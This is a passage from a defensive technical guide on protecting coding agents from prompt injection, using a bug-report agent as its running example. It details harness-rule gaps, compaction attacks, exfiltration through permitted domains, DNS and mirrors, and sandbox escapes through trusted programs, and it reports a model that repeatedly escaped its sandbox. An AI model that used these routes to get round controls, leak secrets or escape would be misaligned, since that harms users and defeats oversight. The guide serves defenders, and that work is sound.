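A check on one tool does little if the agent can get the same effect through another tool. *APEX* (2026) describes a system that checks each action just before it takes effect. The system blocked every attack on five of six benchmarks and let through 0.56% on the sixth. But its guarantee covers only actions that pass through interfaces registered in advance, so a shell with its own network access could bypass a check on the agent's email tool.

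Reviewers sometimes time out and proxies sometimes crash. If the harness then runs the action anyway, an attacker only has to wait for a failure or cause one to get past the control.

| Control | Can hostile text change its decision? | Does it act on the real operation? | Can another tool get around it? | Does it block when it fails? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Yes, both are text in one prompt | No, it only influences what the model requests | Yes, it binds no tool | No |
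| Model training | Yes, though less often | No, for the same reason | Yes, it binds no tool | No |
| Automated reviewer | Yes, the attacker shapes its evidence | Partly, it usually sees a command but not its effects | Yes, where some actions skip review | Depends on the harness |
| Harness rules | No, if the agent can't edit them | Partly, they match the text of a request | Often, through the shell | Only if unmatched requests are refused |
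| Operating system | No | Yes, for local files and processes | Yes, through tools that run outside the sandbox | Yes, if the agent can't start without the sandbox |
| Network proxy | No | Partly, it sees the destination but may not see the content | Yes, unless the operating system closes other routes | Yes, if there is no direct route |
| Remote service | No | Yes, it performs the operation | Yes, if the agent holds a stronger credential | Yes, if it refuses requests it can't authorise |

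Controls hold best in the operating system, the proxy and the remote service, but each has a gap that another must close. For example, a proxy needs the operating system to block direct connections. Neither can determine whether a permitted request to the code-hosting site should be allowed to merge a change, so the site must check that itself. Training and automated review reduce how often a hijacked agent attempts something these controls must block, but preventing a severe outcome, such as a malicious release, shouldn't depend on training or review.

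### Why lists of permitted commands are weak

A program applies harness rules, so hostile text can't override them by persuasion, but the rules can permit more than they appear to. In Claude Code, an allow-rule can let every command that starts with a given word run without a prompt. A rule for Python therefore lets the agent run any Python code it chooses, including code that reads files, deletes them or contacts a server. A rule that allows any such interpreter, meaning a program that runs the code it receives, lets the agent run anything its account can run.

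Rules like this are common. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any command outright and another 43% had interpreter rules that amount to nearly the same thing. These two figures may be shares of all active users, which would mean that almost everyone with a rule had effectively allowed everything. They may instead be shares of only the users with a rule, which would mean that about half of those users had, or roughly a quarter of all active users. Auto mode suspends such rules only until the user switches to another mode.

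Removing interpreters from the list of allowed commands doesn't solve the problem, because test runners, build tools and package managers also run code. Much of that code is in the project, where the bug-report agent can rewrite it. Listing forbidden commands doesn't solve it either. A deny rule guarantees only that the harness will refuse a command that matches it, and a shell usually offers many other ways to get the same effect.

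More careful rules help. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives rules from the user's stated task, asks the user to confirm them before the agent starts, and checks the command, file paths and network destinations in every tool call. Across five models, it raised the average share of attacks blocked from 57% to 87% when the attack came in a skill file, which packages instructions and scripts for an agent, and from 62% to 89.5% when it came in a tool's description. In both cases, more than one attack in ten still succeeded on average. Requests that match no rule go to the user, who must then approve or reject the unfamiliar commands that people find hardest to judge.

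### Limits that exist only in the conversation

A limit the user types into the conversation is weaker still, because it can disappear during compaction, when the harness replaces older messages with a summary.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any without approval. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. When a scripted message then told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the approval requirement and 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it. Repeating the requirement after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. A prompt can only ask the model to follow a requirement, so the model can break it even when it is still in the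 prompt.

The share of limits lost in summaries varies greatly. In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of the limits researchers had inserted into long conversations, many of which were stitched together from unrelated material. Most of the models writing the summaries were open-weight. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summaries kept 81% of users' instructions in 44 real coding sessions. Those summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. These rates are rough because they come from only 269 instructions, sorted by a model.

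Losses also add up over a long session. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, although the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints to be kept. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. But losing the rules didn't explain why agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first summary.

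All of this happened without an attacker. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that biases compaction so that a legitimate limit disappears.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that compaction makes an attacker's text look like the user's. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. This matters for a system such as Progent, which derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request and enforces it on every tool call.

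In one experiment, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked it what a notice said. The notice, written by an attacker, listed a different account as plain data. After compaction reduced the conversation to a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent's permissions allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases when it derived them from the summary, and in none when it derived them only from the user's own words. Progent enforced its permissions correctly each time, but the attacker had influenced the summary. The four tests therefore apply to where a control gets its rules as well as to where it enforces them.

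A better model can't fully solve this. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the chance that a check accepts a value from a record that a legitimate source wrote, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the chance that it accepts one from a record the attacker wrote. Fei and colleagues prove that, for any check that sees only the text,

*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(*P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It ranges from 0, if they are statistically identical, to 1, if a reader could always tell them apart. An attacker who copies the format and typical values of real notices reduces this distance to 0, so the check accepts forged accounts as often as real ones.

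The remedy is to keep the user's messages word for word, somewhere the agent can't alter them, and derive permissions from those alone, while the agent can still work from the summary. When Fei and colleagues reran 40 attacked tasks this way, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent was reading the summary. In their experiments, Progent derived new permissions for each request. Progent's own integrations derive them once per session, so the 290 of 320 result doesn't apply to Progent as shipped. OpenAI made a related change in October 2026 to Codex's reviewer, which now treats summaries as the assistant's words.

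A file permission or repository rule should stop the bug-report agent from changing the release settings. The maintainer can also put the restriction in the prompt, where it will prevent some accidental changes.

### Separating reading from acting

Some designs keep hostile text away from the model that chooses the actions. In the dual-model pattern, one model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools. The reading model's answer is stored in a named variable, such as "summary", which the acting model can use without seeing its contents. *L3M* describes a very strict version, in which the sorting agent could pass on only "yes", "no" or "unclear".

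In plan-then-execute designs, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. A hostile document can't add a step to the list, so it can't turn a request for a summary into a file deletion.

Neither pattern alone protects the values that go into each call. If the plan is to find an address in a document and send a message there, an attacker who controls the document can choose the address without adding a step. This can matter a lot for IPIGuard, which plans its tool calls in advance and allows limited additions. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested it with Qwen3-max. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on AgentDojo, but 45.4% on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread their text over several records in a long task.

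### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines both patterns and also tracks the provenance of each value, meaning where it came from. It works in five steps:

1. A planner model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools and stores its answer as a value.
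4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value made from several others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with a security policy and blocks the call if they break it.

Suppose the maintainer asks the agent to summarise a log file attached to a bug report and email the summary to her colleague Priya. A line in the file falsely gives the attacker's address as Priya's new one. The planner writes its program without seeing the file. The program looks up Priya's address in the team's contacts, has the reading model summarise the file, and sends the summary to that address.

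The line about the new address may mislead the reading model, but the model's output can only go into the summary. The recipient still comes from the contacts and carries that label, so the policy allows the email and Priya receives it. The attacker can put something false in the summary but can't change who receives it.

Now suppose the maintainer asks the agent to send the summary to whoever the file names as the contact. The planner has to take the address from the file, and the interpreter labels it as coming from there. A policy that accepts only recipients from the user or the team's contacts will block the email, even if the address is genuine. Because the label shows only that a stranger supplied the address, someone still has to decide whether to trust that stranger.

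CaMeL also depends on the planner's input being free of hostile text. When Fei and colleagues gave it a compaction summary that contained an injected instruction, the attacker's action succeeded in 3 of 36 banking tasks, compared with none when they removed the injection.

### What CaMeL costs, and a 2026 alternative

Li and colleagues also tested CaMeL against their own system, ToolFence, in 2026. These are their results with Qwen3-max:

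| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, AgentLAB | Average time per AgentDojo task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% | 6.3 s |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% | 35.2% | 81.7 s |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% | 29.4% | 10.3 s |

CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks and took 13 times as long. Li and colleagues attribute the delay to CaMeL's repeated code writing and restricted interpreter. With Llama 3.3 70B, CaMeL again stopped every attack, but the share of tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 37.1%.

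The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, and a model that is better at writing programs might lose fewer tasks under CaMeL. Noise or a different mix of tasks probably explains why CaMeL appeared to complete slightly more tasks under attack (45.2%) than without one, but a loss of more than 20 percentage points on both models is too large to explain that way.

ToolFence keeps the ordinary agent loop and checks the arguments of each call. Before the agent starts, a model that sees only the user's request and trusted tool definitions writes the permissions for the task. Each permission names a tool, specifies where its sensitive arguments may come from, and limits how often the agent may use it. If the user asks for one payment of $100 to a named company, the permission covers that recipient, that amount and one payment. An ordinary program then checks every proposed call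 against these permissions. If an attacker persuades the agent to pay someone else, the program blocks the call, even though the payment tool is permitted.

These argument checks provide most of the protection. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B on another benchmark, removing them raised the rate of successful attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%.

If the agent needs something that the original permissions left out, ToolFence asks a separate model whether to grant it. Removing this step cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% for an agent with no defence. But an attacker may have shaped the proposals this model judges. Li and colleagues found that attackers could make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the task and get an overly broad permission approved. The zeros on AgentDojo come from tests with six fixed attack strategies, so they are weak evidence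 of how well ToolFence would resist an attacker who studies it and adapts.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A coding agent often can't plan its work before it reads untrusted text. The bug-report agent needs the error message to know which file to open, and what it finds in that file determines the next command. Zhao and colleagues therefore call CaMeL incompatible with open-ended agents that choose their tool calls as they go. Fixing permissions at the start can also keep an agent from finishing legitimate tasks, even without an attack. When Fei and colleagues tested sessions with two requests, agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when Progent kept the permissions from the first request, and in 41 of 60 when it derived new ones.

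*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) offers a partial answer by distinguishing between filling in the details of what the user authorised and adding to it. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the file's name but may not add a second recipient. The paper's system, SARA, lets the agent read everything but uses this distinction to review consequential tool calls just before they run. Attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time in its four main tests.

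This distinction is much harder to apply to a shell. A recipient is one value, which a program can compare with the user's request. A shell command can be a whole program, and the maintainer's request to fix the bug barely narrows down which commands are acceptable. Nearly every command the agent runs will depend in some way on the report, so a provenance check strict enough to stop a hostile command would also block most of the agent's work. AgentDojo doesn't settle this, because its tasks involve banking, travel, office work and chat rather than open-ended programming. I think the objection is right about the work of finding and fixing the fault.

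### Which tasks fit

Strict separation suits tasks where the steps are known in advance and untrusted text only supplies content, such as sorting reports, adding labels from a fixed list or sending summaries to known people. It also works when an untrusted document supplies a sensitive value, like an account number, if a person or a trusted record can confirm the value before the agent uses it.

The bug-report agent's work can be split along these lines. One process sorts the reports and notifies maintainers, using a fixed plan and recipients from the team's own list. A second process investigates the fault and writes the patch. It can read anything and choose its own commands, so its limits have to come from the operating system, the network and the services it contacts, and it should hold no secrets. A small program then opens a pull request with the finished patch. The team sets the repository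 and target branch in that program, and the agent can't change either.

None of these checks can show that the patch itself is safe. *APEX* excludes a similar case from its guarantee, in which the user authorises an email reply and the attacker influences only its content. A maintainer still has to read the patch before merging it, and any tests before then should run on a machine without credentials.

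## Limiting commands, files and network access

The team can't list in advance the commands the bug-report agent will choose, but it can limit what any command can access by running the agent's commands in a sandbox. In a sandbox, the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a process can read, write and contact.

### How a sandbox constrains a process

A program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. A sandbox attaches rules to a process, and the kernel applies them to every such request. Any process started by a sandboxed process inherits its rules. If the agent runs a library's tests, and the tests start a build tool that runs a script from a dependency, the tests, the build tool and the script all run under the same limits.

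NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that an application, such as an agent harness, can neither see nor control what a subprocess does once it is running.

On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both sandbox commands with Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own restricted view of the file system. Because these limits apply whatever a command does, Anthropic lets users run sandboxed commands without approving each one.

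### What the agent shares with the host

An operating-system sandbox runs alongside the developer's own files and programs. A container has its own file system but uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. The ratings in this table are Anthropic's general judgments, not measurements.

| | Operating-system sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
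| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared with the host | The kernel, the user's account and any files the rules allow | The kernel, and any folders or services the team connects | The physical hardware, and any folders or services the team connects |
| What an escape needs | A kernel flaw or a gap in the rules | A kernel flaw or an unsafe connection to the host | A hypervisor flaw or an unsafe connection to the host |
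| Strength | Good | Depends on the setup | Excellent if set up correctly |
| Performance overhead | Very low | Low | High |
| Complexity | Low | Medium | Medium to high |

Sharing a kernel is riskier for agents than for most programs, because agents run arbitrary code by design and that code could attack the kernel directly. NVIDIA therefore recommends a virtual machine or something equivalent. It considers gVisor, which handles a container's requests in a separate kernel, better than an ordinary container but possibly weaker than full virtualisation.

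NVIDIA also says that virtualisation overhead is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. This is compatible with Anthropic's "high" rating, which compares virtual machines with other kinds of isolation. A few extra seconds to start a machine hardly matter if the bug-report agent works on a fault for twenty minutes, but the delay would be significant if every command needed a new machine.

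An unsafe connection can undo the protection of a container or virtual machine. A common example is the socket that programs use to control Docker, a widely used container manager. Docker can start containers with broad access to the host, so Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed command use this socket effectively gives that command access to the host.

### Defaults and gaps in Claude Code and Codex

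The two products start from different defaults on a developer's machine:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the sandbox on? | No, the user has to turn it on | Yes |
| What can a sandboxed command read? | Nearly the whole computer | Files almost anywhere |
| Where can it write? | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds | The workspace, which includes temporary directories |
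| What can it contact? | No host until the user, a rule or the permission mode allows it | Nothing until the user allows network access |
| What if the sandbox can't enforce the rules? | If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it | Codex refuses to run the command |

The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex cover only part of the agent. In Claude Code, only shell commands run inside the sandbox. The built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside it, as do local MCP servers and hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set points. A sandbox rule that stops a command from reading a file doesn't stop the built-in reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. Anthropic says the command sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended runs, and advises running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine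 or its separate sandbox runtime, which is still a research preview. Codex's sandbox also leaves out MCP servers, and OpenAI's *Permissions* lists browser tools and approved exceptions as outside it too.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may also ask to rerun it outside. Depending on the permission mode, a person or the classifier decides, but an existing allow rule for that command approves the retry without a prompt. A broad allow rule for Python therefore lets a hijacked agent run Python outside the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off these retries, and setting `failIfUnavailable` to true stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't start.

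Codex has separate settings for allowing network access and filtering it, and the filter is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A developer who turns on access to install one package, and changes nothing else, gives every sandboxed command unrestricted internet access.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents:

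| Control | Attacks it blocks |
| --- | --- |
| Block network connections except to known destinations | Sending out stolen data, or opening a connection through which the attacker controls the machine |
| Block file writes outside the workspace | Planting code that runs later, escaping the sandbox, or changing another program's settings so that it sends data to the attacker |
| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Adding hooks, skills or MCP servers that run outside the sandbox |

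NVIDIA bases the list on its team's experience and gives no figures for how many attacks each control stops. The controls depend on one another. Anthropic notes that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the user's keys, and without file limits, it could alter the system to get network access.

NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but doesn't make it mandatory. This makes some sense if egress (network traffic leaving the agent's environment) is tightly restricted, because a secret that can't leave does limited harm. But the bug-report agent's patch will become public and might contain anything the agent can read, so read limits should also be mandatory for this agent.

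NVIDIA would let a person approve exceptions case by case, but the product should never remember an approval, because a legitimate one could later cover a hostile request. Claude Code, however, offers to remember an approved host for future sessions. Because people refuse so few dangerous commands, an unattended agent should fail when it needs something outside its limits, and the maintainer can change the settings later.

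### Rules for files

An agent that fixes bugs rarely needs to write outside the project and temporary directories. If it can write elsewhere on a developer's machine, an attacker could get it to edit a startup script that runs whenever someone opens a terminal, or to add a file that runs in place of a common program. Either change can take effect after the session ends, so the session itself may look harmless. If a tool needs one more directory, such as a cache, Anthropic recommends adding that path to the sandbox instead of running the tool outside it.

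The defaults for reading are much looser and leave the maintainer's saved logins exposed. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so it protects only those the user names. Blocking everything and then reopening what the task needs is safer. An example from OpenAI denies access to the whole disk, reopens the minimal system paths that common tools require, and lets Codex write in the workspace. A Claude Code setting blocks reads in the home directory and other places that hold user files.

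Rules based on file-name patterns are less reliable. On Linux and Windows, Codex may search for files that match a "deny" pattern before the sandbox starts, and only down to a set depth. A matching file deeper in the project, or one that appears later, may remain readable.

A control should also resolve symbolic links and apply its rules to the real location. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location, and a program that opens the link gets whatever is there, so a link inside the workspace can lead to a file outside it. A harness that checks only the name it receives may approve one file and write another, which is the mismatch Wiz found in approval dialogs. The check should happen at the moment of the write, because the link could change after an earlier check. Codex handles a similar case for Git, the version-control program. A small file in the project can point to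 Git data stored elsewhere, and Codex makes both the file and the data read-only.

Some files inside the workspace also need protection because programs later run them or read settings from them. They include the agent's own settings, editor settings that can launch tasks, and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to many of these files, and an allow-rule can't lift the block. Codex keeps its own settings directory and Git's data read-only. NVIDIA recommends that nobody be able to approve changes to such files through the agent, and that anyone who wants a change make it by hand. Plugins and instruction files raise further problems because the agent loads them itself.

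These protections can miss files that appear during a session. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime builds its list of blocked paths once, at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent downloads later. Anthropic advises reviewing everything that an unattended session created.

A sandbox can't block edits to every file that might run later, because the agent's job is to change some of them. For example, a legitimate fix may need to edit the library's tests or build scripts.

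### Sending network traffic through a proxy

A sandbox that limits only files leaves the network open. *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* (Brennan, 2025) explains that the OpenHands coding agent runs each conversation in its own container, which protects the user's laptop. But the agent still has the source code and a tool for making web requests, so it can send the code to someone else.

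The usual remedy is to remove every direct route to the network and make the agent's programs use a proxy outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a connection goes through these steps:

1. A sandboxed program asks the proxy to connect to a named host.
2. The proxy compares the name with the lists of allowed and denied domains.
3. If the name is allowed, the proxy looks up its address, and refuses the connection if the name leads only to the local machine or certain other local addresses.
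4. The proxy opens the connection and passes the traffic along.

Claude Code gives programs settings that point them to the proxy. A hostile program can ignore those settings, but its connection will fail because the proxy is the only route out of the sandbox. The proxy has to run outside the sandbox, since a hijacked agent could otherwise stop it or change its list.

The list of allowed domains starts empty. When a command needs a host that isn't on the list, Claude Code may ask the user. In auto mode, the agent names the hosts a command needs and the classifier reviews them. In bypass mode, the proxy allows unlisted hosts. Setting `strictAllowlist` to true makes the proxy refuse them in every mode. The bug-report agent should use this setting, because otherwise a person or model may have to decide whether to allow an unfamiliar host without a good way to judge it. The setting covers only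 sandboxed commands, so the team must restrict the built-in web tool separately or run the whole agent behind one proxy.

### Why a permitted domain can still leak data

A domain rule controls which site the agent contacts, but not whose account on that site receives the data. Code-hosting sites and cloud storage services let strangers open accounts and upload files. If the bug-report agent can reach such a site to download a dependency, it may also be able to upload private data to an attacker's account there. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can make this kind of upload possible.

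Ready-made lists of allowed domains make the problem worse. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset for installing dependencies in Codex's cloud version that allows about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. The preset saves a team a lot of trial and error, but it also gives a hijacked agent many places to send data.

Encryption limits what the proxy can check. Claude Code's proxy doesn't normally decrypt traffic, so it relies on the host name that the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could potentially exploit this to reach hosts that aren't on the list. A team that needs a stronger guarantee can run its own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. Such a proxy can also enforce narrower rules:

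| What the rule permits | What could still leave |
| --- | --- |
| Any request to a code-hosting site | Files of any size, to any account the agent can use there |
| Only requests that retrieve information | Short pieces of data placed in the address of a request |
| Only requests that retrieve the library's own repository | Very little, if the proxy checks the full address |
| Only requests made with the team's own account | Whatever that account may send, including anything it can publish |

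Codex's cloud version can limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the web methods that normally retrieve information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a request can still leak an access token in its web address, so the team also has to restrict which destinations the agent can reach. Administrators can specify full web addresses as well as domains in the firewall for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, although some of GitHub's own hosts always stay open.

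Limits on the account or repository work best when the agent doesn't hold the main credential. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issues separate credentials for the agent to access the repository from inside. Even then, letting the agent write to a public repository is risky, because an attacker can read whatever it puts there.

### Why name lookups need control

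Looking up a host's name can leak data even if the proxy would block the connection that follows. Connecting to a host by name requires getting its numerical address from a name server. Whoever runs the name server for a domain can see the names looked up under that domain, and a name is long enough to contain part of a secret.

NVIDIA recommends allowing DNS lookups only through designated trusted servers. A trusted server that forwards every query would still pass on any data encoded in the names, so it should also refuse names outside the permitted list. Claude Code's proxy looks up a name only after checking that it is on the permitted list, which avoids the problem for programs that use the proxy.

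The address returned by a DNS lookup also needs checking, because a permitted name can lead to the local machine or a private network, where services often trust any caller. Claude Code refuses names that lead only to the machine itself or to the address where cloud providers offer machine credentials, but a permitted name may still reach a company's internal network. Codex also blocks private networks, unless the user makes an exception. OpenAI says its check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because Codex doesn't restrict the later connection to the address it checked. OpenAI advises teams that expect hostile DNS servers to also restrict outbound traffic at a lower layer of the network.

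### When trusted programs act on the agent's files

A sandboxed agent can obey every file rule and still affect the host. In July 2026, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, reported seven ways across the security boundaries of four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. They trace the failures to four causes:

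- sandbox rules that allowed everything except a list of known dangers
- project settings that could start programs
- commands that a tool considered safe because of their names
- background services that had more rights than the agent and accepted its requests

The vendors fixed five of the seven. Google did not patch the other two, both in Antigravity, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*. It classed them as hard to exploit because a user would have to be tricked or trust a project containing hostile instructions. The bug-report agent easily meets that condition, because its maintainer trusts a project that receives text from strangers every day.

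The three researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that watches for these handoffs, so the company benefits if people think sandboxes are insufficient. But the vendors' fixes confirm most of the findings. The researchers go too far when they conclude that an agent that can write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". The sandbox still blocks direct damage, and a hostile file does nothing until a program with more rights opens it. The editor and its extensions may do this within moments on a developer's laptop, but it won't happen on a separate machine whose disk no other program reads.

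A shared folder can therefore make a virtual machine much less useful. The agent has its own kernel, but if the machine shares the project folder with the maintainer's laptop, her editor still reads every file the agent writes there. She may be almost as exposed to this kind of attack as with an ordinary sandbox on the laptop.

The agent's output remains untrusted after the team copies it out of the sandbox. The maintainer can reduce the risk by taking only a patch (a text file that lists the changed lines) and reading it before any program acts on the changed files.

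The Next Web reports that OpenAI disclosed that its own model had repeatedly escaped its sandbox, so teams should test their isolation against an agent that is skilled at finding gaps. They can start with simple checks from inside the sandbox, by trying to read a file outside the workspace, write to a protected path, and contact an unlisted host, first through the proxy and then directly. In Claude Code, the agent has to run these checks, because commands that a person types at its prompt usually run outside the sandbox. A capable agent can then look for less obvious gaps on a test machine that holds nothing valuable and has no route to other systems.

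### A disposable machine for the bug-report agent

The bug-report agent doesn't need the maintainer's laptop. For each report, the team could run it like this:

1. A small program that the agent can't change starts a new virtual machine and copies in the public repository and the text of the report.
2. A setup script installs the library's usual dependencies from a package mirror, a server run by the team that holds approved copies of packages.
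3. The agent starts. It can reach only the mirror and the service that runs its model.
4. The agent looks for the fault, edits the code and runs the tests.
5. The outside program exports a patch, checks it and destroys the machine.
6. The maintainer reads the patch, and a separate program opens the pull request.

The machine has no copy of the maintainer's home directory, so it doesn't contain her saved logins, server keys or employer's code. Leaving these files out is more reliable than hiding them, because a missing file needs no deny rule. The machine also has no shared folders and no connection to the laptop's Docker service. The team runs the whole harness inside the machine, so the same boundary covers file tools, hooks and MCP servers.

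Using a new machine for each report also stops a hostile report from leaving something behind for the next one. NVIDIA warns that long-running sandboxes collect secrets, private code and tools from earlier work. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises separate environments for workloads that must not share data.

Codex's cloud version separates setup from the agent's work in much the same way. Its setup scripts can access the internet and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. Setup can be risky too, because installing a package may run its author's code. The team should start from code that maintainers have already merged and avoid giving the setup script any secrets.

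The agent must contact its model, so the network rules have to allow requests to the model provider, which accepts large amounts of text. If those requests can use any customer's API key, a hijacked agent might send data to an attacker's account with the same provider. A proxy that adds the team's own key to each request, and refuses requests that arrive with another key, would prevent this and keep the team's key out of the agent's machine.

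Before exporting a patch, the outside program should reject changes to build-server workflows, release settings, Git hooks, and editor and agent settings. It should also reject new symbolic links and binary files, which a reviewer can't easily read. It can allow changes to the dependency list but flag them for the maintainer.

### What breaks, and how to restore it

Strict limits will stop some ordinary development work. Most of it can be restored without opening the whole machine or network:

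| What fails | Narrow way to restore it | Broad change to avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installing a package the mirror doesn't have | A maintainer checks the package and adds one version to the mirror | Allowing every public registry |
| Downloading a private dependency | The outside program fetches it and copies it in | Putting a company-wide token in the machine |
| Tests that need a database | Start a test database inside the machine, with invented data | Letting the agent reach a shared database |
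| Tests that use Docker | Run a separate Docker service inside the virtual machine | Connecting the host's Docker service |
| Git over an SSH connection | Copy the repository in and take a patch out | Giving the agent the maintainer's keys |
| Looking up an error on the web | Use a search index that doesn't fetch live pages | Allowing every website |

The mirror should hold a fixed set of packages and refuse uploads from the agent's machine. If it fetches any package the agent asks for, the package name can carry data out, as a name lookup can. The web search option comes from Codex, which by default returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to hostile pages but that users should still treat the results as untrusted.

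Copying a private dependency into the machine keeps the token out, but a hijacked agent can still read the private code and put parts of it in the patch, which the pull request would then publish. If the tests can't run without the private package, the team could replace it with a simplified test version, or let the agent write the patch without it and run the full tests later on another machine. If neither works, a maintainer has to check the patch for private material before the pull request opens.

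Claude Code lets users exempt chosen commands from its sandbox, which is often tempting when a tool such as Docker can't run inside it. An exempt command has the user's full access, and Anthropic warns that if it acts on a file in the project, the agent may be able to change that file and so control what runs outside the sandbox. Moving the tool into the virtual machine avoids the need for an exemption.

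These controls take time to set up. Brennan notes that large organisations can usually reuse their existing staff network policies, while small startups often have none. The maintainers of a small library could instead use a vendor's cloud service. Anthropic runs cloud sessions in isolated virtual machines behind a network allowlist, and OpenAI runs Codex's cloud tasks in isolated containers. The maintainers would still need to check which domains the service permits and what the connected account can change. If the agent has to run on a maintainer's laptop, the maintainer should at least run the whole harness in a container that has no access to the home directory or Docker socket and can reach only a short list of hosts.

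## Limiting credentials

A sandbox limits what a process can do on the machine where it runs, but a credential lets the process act on someone else's machine. If the bug-report agent holds the release token and can contact the release service, it can publish a release. The service checks that the token is valid and covers publishing, but it can't detect that a stranger's bug report led to the request. The team could block the service at the network proxy, but not if the agent needs that service for its work. A stolen token also works from any other computer.

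### The agent, its user and the task

Each request from an agent involves the program that sends it, the person the agent is working for, and the rights that person has granted for the task. Many setups represent all three with a single login. When the maintainer starts the agent from her terminal, its requests to the code-hosting site identify only her account.

Let *U* be the set of actions the user may take, *A* the set the team ever allows this agent to take, and *T* the set the user has granted for this task. The service should allow only the actions that belong to all three sets:

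*U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

The maintainer is allowed to publish releases, so publishing is in *U*. If the team never lets this agent publish, publishing isn't in *A*, and the service rejects the agent's attempts to publish. But if the agent uses the maintainer's login, the service can't apply *A* or *T*, and the agent can do everything she can.

*U* matters most when several people share an agent. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example of a patching agent that deletes firewall logs, the requester is outside the privileged IT group, so checking the requester's rights as well as the agent's would have prevented the deletion. That check doesn't help when a stranger hijacks an agent working for the maintainer, because the agent still acts on her behalf, and the team then depends on *A* and *T* being small.

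*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly share their own passwords and tokens with agents. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The team can then see in the logs that the agent acted for the maintainer, and can cut off the agent without locking her out. The post also warns about agents that ask for a secret partway through a task. MCP has a feature for requesting more input from the user, and a user who answers with a password lets the agent impersonate them.

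### Novee's findings in automated build systems

Agents on build servers often run unattended in jobs that also hold secrets for other purposes. Elad Meged of Novee Security examined how Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use coding agents on their own public repositories, and presented the results at Black Hat in August 2026. The fullest account is Help Net Security's interview with him, *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). According to the interview, he used the vendors' default configurations and, for Google, the one its documentation recommends for untrusted input.

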